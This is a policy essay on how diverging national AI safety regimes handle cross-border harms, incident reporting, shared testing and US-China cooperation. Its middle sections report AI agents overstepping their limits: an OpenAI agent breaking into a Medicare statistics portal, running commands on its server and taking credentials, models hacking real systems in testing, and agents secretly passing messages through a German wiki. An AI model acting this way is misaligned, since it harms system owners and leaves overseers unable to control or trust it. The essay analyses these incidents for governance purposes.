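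Open weights also let outsiders test and improve a model. A university in Nairobi could test GLM-5.3's refusals in Swahili without asking Z.ai, and retrain the model if they were poor. But testers can miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions. According to Just Security, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

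The two arguments conflict mainly over the most capable models. A hospital can summarise patient records with a year-old model, and publishing that model's weights gives attackers little they did not already have. The case for withholding weights is stronger when a model has new and dangerous abilities, because nobody can undo a release, while waiting delays importers by some months.

Importers also depend on a foreign government for access to the next version. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights of models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten best. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property. The proposal would not cover access through apps and APIs, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls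 could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

The proposal also does not cover weights that are already public. An Indian company that runs GLM-5.3 could therefore keep using it indefinitely, but Z.ai might need Beijing's permission to publish the model's successor.

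## What fragmented standards do to safety

Fragmentation, meaning several regimes whose requirements, tests or definitions do not match, is much more dangerous when harms can cross borders. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, attackers could use it against people in any country, however strict that country's rules were. By contrast, a bank in Mombasa that uses a badly tested credit-scoring system mostly harms borrowers in Kenya.

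### Local and cross-border harms

A local harm affects only the places where people use the system. If the Mombasa bank's system rejects good applicants because they earn most of their income in cash, borrowers in Lyon are not affected. Kenya can also deal with the problem itself, because the bank is located there and a regulator can inspect its decisions. France and Kenya could set different limits on such errors without endangering each other's residents.

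A cross-border harm reaches people in countries where nobody chose to use the system. Cyberattacks are the clearest example. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity in a year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The agency named hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, and added the unintended actions of AI agents as a new source of danger. An Australian law on the AI products Australians buy would not stop a foreign criminal from attacking an Australian hospital or cover an agent that escapes from a test in California.

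The same system can cause both kinds of harm. Wren might treat loan applicants in Mombasa unfairly and also help someone there attack a bank in Lyon. Some harms that look local also cross borders. X promised to block Grok's sexualised images of real people only in places where such images are illegal, so a user in a permissive country could still make a picture of a woman in Nairobi and send it to her neighbours.

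### Ten developers, one of them careless

Imagine ten developers of frontier models. Nine of them each have a 1% chance per year of causing a serious cross-border incident, and the tenth has a 20% chance. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.80 ≈ 26.9%

The table shows how the total changes when the developers become safer or follow a common standard.

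| Change | Chance of at least one incident in a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 26.9% |
| The nine careful developers halve their risk | 23.5% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 17.8% |
| All ten have the present average risk, 2.9% | 25.5% |
| All ten have a risk of 1% | 9.6% |

Even if the nine careful developers became perfectly safe, a 20% risk would remain. Governments that can regulate only those nine can therefore do little to protect their own citizens. A common standard that only brought everyone to the present average would hardly change the total risk either, because the careful developers would become less safe as the careless one improved.

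The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because developers use similar training methods and test environments and so can share a flaw. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This could be because of a shared flaw, or because the attack made everyone check at the same time.

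Suppose the nine careful developers all rely on the same test software, so that in any year either all nine have an incident or none does. The chance of at least one incident falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or 20.8%. However, there is a 1% chance of nine incidents in the same year, which would be practically impossible if they were independent. Emergency teams that can handle one incident may not cope with nine. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often a bad year happens and understates how bad it could be.

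The calculation also leaves out how developers respond to one another. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents, which may have made another less likely. Competition can make incidents more likely, as in models of an AI race. If strict rules slow the nine careful developers, their customers may move to the tenth.

### Whether developers escape to weaker regimes

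A developer may respond to stricter rules by placing an activity where the rules are weaker, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. In *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, Fattahi (2026) predicts that arbitrage will increase and that some AI development will relocate, but names no company that has moved.

A company can also avoid rules without moving. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose "avoision." When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Under the EU's AI Act, a company could try to keep a product outside the law's scope, claim an exemption, or get it into a category with lighter duties.

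A company could try something similar with a hiring tool by having a recruiter approve each ranking and claiming the tool does not act autonomously. People tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the recruiter might catch few mistakes. This loophole looks narrower than Yew and colleagues suggest, because the Act's definition of an AI system mentions systems that produce recommendations. Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that there was still little documentation of companies avoiding the Act in these ways, and they draw many of their examples from other fields.

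Compliance costs give small companies more reason than large ones to move work out of the EU. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, which could be a serious expense for a start-up but is well under 1% of the cost of developing a leading model. Frontier developers that want European customers also have little to gain from moving anything except internal training and testing, which the EU AI Act may not cover.

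Law affects where developers want to train models. OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary committee that copyright law would have to change to encourage training in Australia, according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Australian security agencies want the companies to train there because it would give the government "access and influence". A government with that aim might also be tempted to relax its safety rules. But no frontier developer appears to have moved its training or testing abroad to avoid a safety law so far.

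### The agent in the Medicare portal

There is much better evidence that incidents can cross a border without the affected country hearing about them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and it read internal files and wrote one of its own. Anews' *OpenAI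 apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported that the portal held aggregate statistics and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

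| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
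| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. Better monitoring could have shortened that period, but a duty to report incidents soon after discovering them would not have. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack in July led it to review billions of earlier test and training runs. It then took another 29 days to tell Australia.

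The Australian government added its own delay. OpenAI had written to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Senior officials elsewhere in the government learned of it a week later. In 2024 the national audit office had rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

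The email also wrongly said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. On 28 September OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials. An agency that relied on the email might have left stolen passwords in use.

OpenAI was slow to disclose other incidents too. Its agents used a German wiki as a message board, and the company kept quiet about it for weeks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The problem extended to the US, where congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had not given members of Congress the information they had requested about its incidents, including what had happened to credentials and data its models took.

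### Which reporting duties applied

No Australian law seems to have clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. In April 2026 the Australian Government had said in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) that its approach would build on existing law. Rules on breaches of personal data would probably not have required a report, because the portal held only aggregate statistics.

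Foreign rules would not have helped much either. California's reporting duty probably did not apply to a breach that hurt nobody. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day reporting deadline, which, counted from 12 August, would have passed more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and OpenAI could have argued that the AI Act did not cover an internal model. Several countries can therefore have reporting duties without any of them requiring a developer to warn the country where the harm occurred.

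It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke Australian criminal law. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article compiled by the news aggregator Head Topics, states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation is poor evidence that the breach was legal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

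### What OpenAI told parliament

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. He apologised and said OpenAI had waited to learn more before contacting the people affected. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The email was still inaccurate about the credentials after the wait, so the need to learn more is a weak defence of the delay.

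Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. A country may therefore depend on a foreign developer to learn that an agent has entered its systems. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

Kwon said OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, even with partial information. It was also monitoring models as they worked during training, with an alarm for unauthorized internet use. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* adds that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

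Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Both companies said they would welcome a duty to report incidents. Much of this testimony concerned company records that the committee could not inspect. The documents released in November support the main dates but cannot show whether OpenAI's new monitoring works.

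In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. A recommendation it accepted only asks it to "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. A future Australian reporting duty would be a real threat to OpenAI, which does business in the country, but much less of one to a developer with no staff or customers there.

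### Incompatible tests and duplicated paperwork

When two institutes get different results for the same model, the danger depends on how governments use those results. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, each of two tests has a 70% chance of finding it, and the tests miss it independently. If the model must pass both tests before release, it gets through 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). That rises to 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) if the developer needs to pass only one.

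Different tests in different countries can make people safer, provided that a failure in one country has consequences in the others. The danger is that a developer publishes the favourable result and ignores the unfavourable one. There is no well-documented case of a harmful model reaching the public this way.

Developers also complain of having to prove the same thing several times. Fattahi claims that multinational companies cannot build a single compliance programme. That claim is too strong for frontier safety, since Wren's developer could use the same biological weapons tests for its European and Californian reports. The developer would still need people to rewrite the findings for each authority. If this took three full-time employees, it would use 3% of a safety team of 100 but 30% of a team of ten.

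Duplicated reporting plausibly takes people away from safety work, but most of the evidence comes from outside AI. Geomastery's *A harder target* reports that the Australian Department of Home Affairs, in a review of its cybersecurity strategy, acknowledged that compliance reporting takes scarce staff away from improving defences and responding to incidents. This account is second-hand and concerns ordinary cybersecurity. A count of the hours AI safety researchers spend on duplicated reports would be more useful, but developers do not appear to publish one.

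Failing to prevent incidents can cost a large developer far more than paperwork. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents. That daily cost is roughly the highest estimate Yew and colleagues cite for bringing one system or model into line with the AI Act.

### Who is responsible for an agent

In the Medicare case, it was at least clear whose agent was involved, because OpenAI had built the model, set the task and run the agent. Other cases could be much harder. A Nairobi firm might use Wren to manage its orders, and its agent might pass a task to another company's agent in Singapore, and that second agent might then break into a hospital's computers in Lyon. The hospital could blame either company or the developer of either model.

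In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn that responsibility can get lost each time one agent delegates work to another. They also argue that European, American and Chinese rules contain irreconcilable conflicts, so a company may become liable in one country by complying with another's law. They propose a system for managing these risks but do not measure how often the conflicts occur.

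Different countries' laws can overlap instead of leaving a gap. Fattahi describes how Singapore's framework for AI agents treats organisations as legally accountable for what their agents do. One of Australia's proposals is a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. If both applied to the attack on the hospital, the company running the agent and the developer could both be responsible. They might argue over who pays, but the hospital would be better off than if each country's law placed responsibility on somebody in another country whom its courts could not reach.

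### The case for regulatory diversity

Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best, which is a good reason to let governments try different ones. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day Singapore launched its voluntary framework for AI agents. In a few years, other governments may be able to compare the results of the binding law and the voluntary framework, which they couldn't do if every country had adopted the same rule.

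Governments can also combine ideas that others have tried. Australia is considering requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, as California does, and to allow independent assessments of their models, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. It may also add its own criminal offence. If that offence makes developers so cautious that they stop offering useful products, other countries can avoid copying it.

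Differing standards also limit the damage from one regulator's error. The EU and California use the computing power spent on training to decide which models need closer attention. If a developer found a way to train a dangerous model with far less, the model could fall below both thresholds. The European Commission could still designate it for closer attention, but only if officials noticed it. If every country relied on the same threshold, they could all miss the model, whereas a country that looked at models' abilities instead might catch it.

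People in different countries may also want different things from AI. In an August 2026 survey by JWS Research, reported by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians regarded AI mainly as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. A country where more people see an opportunity could reasonably accept more mistakes from a medical chatbot in exchange for quicker access to advice, especially if doctors are scarce. If the country set its own standards, the people the chatbot would harm or help could vote on that choice, which they could not do if regulators in Brussels or Washington made it for them.

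A government can act alone much faster than it can get others to agree. Australia announced its plans less than seven weeks after Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach. An international agreement would probably take years, and the compromise might be weaker than the rules the strictest countries would have adopted on their own.

### When each side is right

For harms like unfair credit decisions, the case for letting standards differ is usually stronger. But it holds only if the government can act against whoever caused the harm and the people affected have some say in the rules. If Kenya has no officials who can examine the Mombasa bank's system, its freedom to choose its own standard does little to help a rejected borrower. Other countries can learn from Kenya's standard only if someone measures and publishes the results.

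The case for a common minimum is stronger for cyberattacks and other harms that cross borders. People in Nairobi cannot vote on how a laboratory in California or Beijing tests its agents, but they may suffer if the tests fail. A minimum would help most if it applied to the least careful developer and was strict enough to change what that developer does. If only the nine careful developers in the example adopted it and halved their risk, the chance of an incident would still be 23.5%. The minimum would also have to leave countries free to set stricter rules, or an error in it would bind everyone.

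Even standards for cross-border harms can differ in some ways. Britain and the United States can use different cyber tests and still protect each other, if each tells the other about dangerous results in time to delay a release. Standards for incident reports can vary less, because a warning is useful only if it reaches somebody who can protect the system under attack.

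## How different national regimes could work together

Governments can cooperate on AI safety without adopting the same laws. They can warn one another about incidents, agree on common tests, accept each other's approvals, or commit to a binding minimum standard. A government gives up little control over its own rules by sharing warnings, and much more by accepting a binding minimum. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other but have not explained publicly how the warnings will work.

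### Warning each other about incidents

A government can have a selfish reason to warn a rival it does not trust. Suppose a Wren agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into the control system of a water company in Wuhan. Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from American computers, and their government might take it for an American operation. If US officials called quickly, they could tell China which addresses to block and explain that nobody had ordered the attack. This would let China limit the damage and reduce the risk of retaliation against the US.

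During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and a regular dialogue on AI. The official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", wherever the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still used "AI". The difference in wording matters little as long as both terms refer to the same technology.

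The two sides also differed on timing, with the White House expecting the next exchange "by November" and China expecting it in November. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue and had already held a first session. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* instead called the November talks the first. The ministry's account is more plausible because the White House also referred to a "next" exchange.

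Before the summit, the governments had discussed a channel for notifying each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Economic officials then discussed early warnings in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

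Many practical details are still missing. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which governments negotiated within months of the Chernobyl disaster, is much more specific. It requires a country to tell any state that may be affected when and where the accident happened, and to supply data for estimating the danger. An equivalent report on an AI incident might cover which systems the agent entered, which addresses it used, whether it was still running and whether it had taken passwords. OpenAI's email to Australia about the Medicare breach was wrong about the passwords.

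Nobody independently checks a warning before it is sent, and the sending government may not know about the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, and no general federal law requires American developers to report such incidents to Washington. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, so Beijing may learn of a Chinese incident sooner than Washington learns of an American one, though it might not pass the news on. For the US, a federal reporting duty would probably improve the channel more than better equipment would.

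A government may also keep quiet because a warning reveals a weakness that its rival could exploit. Or it could abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. The other side may also not answer, as when China's military declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced a promise of faster work on military crisis communications. That work might make a refusal less likely.

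### What happened in Shenzhen and what to expect from Miami

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

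Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026). *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, adds that China described a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The US had not yet published its own account. Neither report gives a date for opening the warning channel.

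BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) bases its headline on an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what that meant, he replied that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations to control or suppress AI.

The reported Chinese account contains no agreement on guardrails. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* lists the subjects of the declaration that Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, adopted in Shenzhen as strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations (UN), and AI is not among them. The report of agreed guardrails is therefore wrong. Trump described an opinion that he said both men held, which creates no obligations for either country.

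The two leaders differ, but the difference should not be exaggerated. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Neither account reports Xi proposing a specific limit on frontier models. In September, Xi also acknowledged that the countries compete in AI but said they had even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

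The next opportunity is the summit of the G20 group of large economies, near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, so there are no results yet (TASR, *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami*, 2026). Xi said in September that he intended to go. By 4 December, Trump would say only that China would be represented, not by whom (*Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația*, 2026). The main themes are cutting regulation, energy security and new technologies. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the US was hollowing out the agenda, and a detailed AI agreement would be surprising.

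### Running common tests

Institutes that run common tests exchange prompts, instructions, grading rules and results, so each can check the others' work by repeating it. Institutes can join fairly easily because they don't have to promise to act on the results.

The main group for cooperation between national regimes is an international network that began in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The members first called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as do the new names of the American and British institutes. It also describes the work fairly, since the network develops methods and cannot approve or stop a model. After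 its joint test in ten languages, for example, it could not make either developer fix the weaknesses found.

China did not join the network at its founding. Foreign institutes can still talk to the China AI Safety and Development Association, and the exchange on testing that Bessent described would give China a direct arrangement with the US outside the network.

Testing each other's models would be harder because access is uneven. CAISI can download GLM-5.3, but a Chinese institute can neither download Claude nor buy access to it. Each country could test its own closed models and send the results to the other, but the recipient would have to take them on trust.

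An open-weight model could help to build that trust. Suppose CAISI and a Chinese institute each draw 200 tasks at random from a common bank and run them on GLM-5.3, which can solve 40% of the tasks in the bank. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

Chance alone would make the two scores differ by no more than 10 points in about 95% of such comparisons. A difference of 25 points would show that the institutes were doing something differently, and they could look for the cause. If the scores agreed, each institute would have some evidence that the other was competent, but not that it was honest about its secret models.

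Some tests are also too sensitive to share. A detailed question about making a pathogen could help someone make it, and a realistic hacking task might reveal a software flaw that an intelligence service wants to keep secret. Rival countries would probably have to begin with less sensitive tests, such as checking whether an AI agent stays within the limits of its task.

### Recognising another country's approval

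Under mutual recognition, one government accepts a certificate or test from another instead of repeating the work. In aviation, Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if the issuing country's requirements meet an international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets that minimum and audits how well each country supervises aviation.

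Countries comply because they want their airlines to fly abroad. The US also checks for itself whether foreign aviation authorities meet the ICAO minimum, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new services to the US with their own aircraft. Kenya passed in 2017, and Kenya Airways began flying from Nairobi to New York the next year. The American inspectors examined the Kenyan authority responsible for checking aircraft, so they did not need to examine every Kenyan aircraft themselves.

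When regulators recognise each other's approvals, one regulator's mistake can still spread to the others. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, the first in Indonesia and the second in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation authority had certified the model after leaving some of the work to Boeing's own employees, and other authorities had relied heavily on its judgement. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the US did. European regulators had kept enough engineers of their own to carry out a separate review, and they let the aircraft fly again about ten weeks after the US did.

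AI lacks most of what makes this system work. An aircraft has an approved design, and its manufacturer needs permission to make important changes. The developer of a hosted model may change its filters every week, so a certificate for Wren could be out of date within days. Authorities would have to agree on which changes require a new test. They also have no common pass mark for frontier models, and most countries have no institute that could judge such a model.

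Aviation also has rules on who investigates an accident. The country where it happens normally leads, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built may take part. After the Medicare breach, Australia depended largely on OpenAI's own account of what its agent had done.

The EU's AI Act leaves room for mutual recognition. Under Article 39, a testing body outside the EU can assess high-risk systems if its country has an agreement with the Union. But providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves, and the Act does not require a certificate for general-purpose models, so there would often be no outside assessment to recognise. Singapore and the US took a smaller step in 2023 by publishing a "crosswalk" that matches parts of Singapore's AI testing framework to parts of NIST's risk framework. A company can use it to avoid writing the same evidence twice, although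 neither government has to accept the other's conclusion.

Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that governments should ask whether foreign rules protect people equally well, even if they work differently, a test he calls "functional equivalence". His project studied 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, spanning a decade, and found many shared goals. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific group APEC emphasises officials' approval before a system is used, while ASEAN wants people to be told when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov sees both as ways to make AI decisions open to challenge.

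These two rules do not always protect people equally well. A rejected borrower in Mombasa can complain if she is told that an AI system scored her. If an official approved the system but nobody told her about it, she may never know there is anything to complain about. Functional equivalence is a better guide where governments can measure the result, which they cannot do just by comparing documents that share a goal. If two regimes both kept successful jailbreaks below 1% in a test they trusted, how they did it would matter much less.

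### Enforcing a binding minimum through trade

Robert Trager and 11 co-authors proposed a binding system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Governments would set up an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each country to license and inspect its own developers. The organisation would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards and was enforcing them.

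Certified countries would use trade restrictions to put pressure on uncertified jurisdictions. They would ban imports of goods made with AI from those jurisdictions at any point in the supply chain, and they could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs there. For example, if the EU and Kenya were certified and a third country let its developers skip the required tests, the EU and Kenya could refuse that country's AI services and products made with them. Its developers would then have a reason to ask their government for stricter rules.

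Parts of this already exist in other fields. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, assesses countries and lists those with weak controls. It added Kenya to its "grey list" in 2024. Banks treat customers in listed countries with more suspicion, which gives governments a strong reason to get off the list.

Trade law need not prevent a certification scheme for AI. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against how the US applied its ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The US had in effect demanded that other countries copy its programme. After the US agreed to accept different programmes that worked as well, the WTO upheld the ban in 2001. An AI scheme would probably be more likely to survive a challenge if it allowed the same flexibility. But the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a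 dispute might never get a final ruling.

The most serious objection is that the threat of lost trade works best against the countries whose participation matters least. Suppose a country would lose 5 by complying and 20 by being cut off from trade with certified countries. It should join if it believes the threat. But the certified countries would also lose trade, perhaps 2 by excluding a small country and 60 by excluding the United States, which supplies many of their AI services. If they value the added safety at 30 in both cases, they will carry out the threat only against the small country. The plan therefore needs at least one of the two main AI powers as a founder, and preferably both.

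Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the ban. They can test a refrigerator for a banned gas, but they cannot tell from a shirt whether the factory used an uncertified model to plan its shifts. The ban would be much easier to apply to AI services and chips, which have identifiable suppliers, though a company could still run a downloaded model without disclosing it.

Trager and his co-authors limited their proposal to civilian AI because states are especially unwilling to accept outside control of military AI. This limit makes an agreement more likely, but a government could evade the rules by moving a dangerous training run into a defence laboratory. Poorer countries might also object that the organisation would punish them for lacking inspectors while the states with the most dangerous models wrote the standards. Money and training for their regulators would partly address this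 objection, and giving these countries votes on the standards would address more of it.

The closest thing to a binding agreement so far is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) counts the EU and 18 countries among the signatories, including Britain, Canada and Japan, but notes that none had ratified it by March 2026. It needs five ratifications to take effect. The convention focuses more on rights than on frontier risks, and it includes no trade penalty for countries that stay out.

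### What the UN, the summits and China's proposal have produced

Several international forums could host a broader agreement, but most of what they have produced is non-binding.

| Forum | What it has produced | Who stayed out or objected |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits since 2023 | Joint declarations, companies' safety commitments, the International AI Safety Report, and the start of the institutes' network | The US and UK refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 |
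| UN scientific panel | A body of 40 experts that is meant to summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy | The US voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A yearly meeting of governments and others, with a summary by its chairs | The US opposes central international control of AI |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A Chinese proposal of July 2025, with Shanghai as the suggested headquarters | US policy is to counter Chinese influence in bodies that govern AI |

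The summits have achieved the most, mainly by starting work that continued between meetings. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the US and China both signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm, but it committed neither country to any test or limit. Later summits gave more attention to investment and access to AI. The US endorsed the final declaration in New Delhi in 2026, but its delegation also rejected global governance of AI.

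The UN can include countries that have no frontier developer and no place in the institutes' network. Its scientific panel could give officials in Nairobi an assessment of the evidence that neither the US nor the Chinese government had written alone. But the panel cannot demand access to a model, and both the panel and the Global Dialogue deal only with non-military AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 despite American opposition, but that opposition makes American developers' confidential results less likely to reach the panel.

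Wide membership has not given earlier texts much force either. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that the AI recommendations from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, are not legally binding. Golpayegani and colleagues describe UNESCO's recommendation, which 193 countries support, as a consensus of all recognised countries, but the US was not a member when UNESCO adopted it in 2021.

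China presents its organisation as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries and coordinate rules. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said after the September summit that China also wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak. The two aims are compatible if the new organisation supports the UN's work, but harder to reconcile if it becomes a separate group led by Beijing. The offer of training and cheaper technology may be reason enough for an importing country to join. The proposal does not set out how foreign inspectors would check a Chinese developer.

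### Whether rivals agree on the gravest risks

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies four concerns shared by laws, guidance and company frameworks in several countries: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that escape human control. It also finds growing support for testing before release and for reporting serious incidents, perhaps within 72 hours.

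The European Code, California's SB 53 and China's Framework 3.0 also show that regimes overlap on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the commentary overstates how strong this overlap is. It lists Brazil among the countries that have passed laws, although Brazil's bill has only passed the Senate. Some of its examples are voluntary frameworks from a company or laboratory, such as the UAE's G42 and the Shanghai AI Lab, and these do not bind any government.

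It also supports a common threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations, together with exceptional capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models took only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If a model had to meet both conditions, all of them would be exempt, including GLM-5.3, which has advanced cyber abilities. Governments that agree on a danger could therefore still exempt a model that poses it.

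The US and China could agree about the danger and still not accept a limit on training, since countries in the race models may cut precautions even when they know the risk. Shared concern makes warnings and joint research easier, but a limit also has to overcome Sacks's objection that the US cannot verify China's promises.

### Which promises others could check

Sacks's objection is stronger for some promises than for others:

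| Promise | Can a rival check it with present methods? |
|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework and test results | Yes, though the results may be selective |
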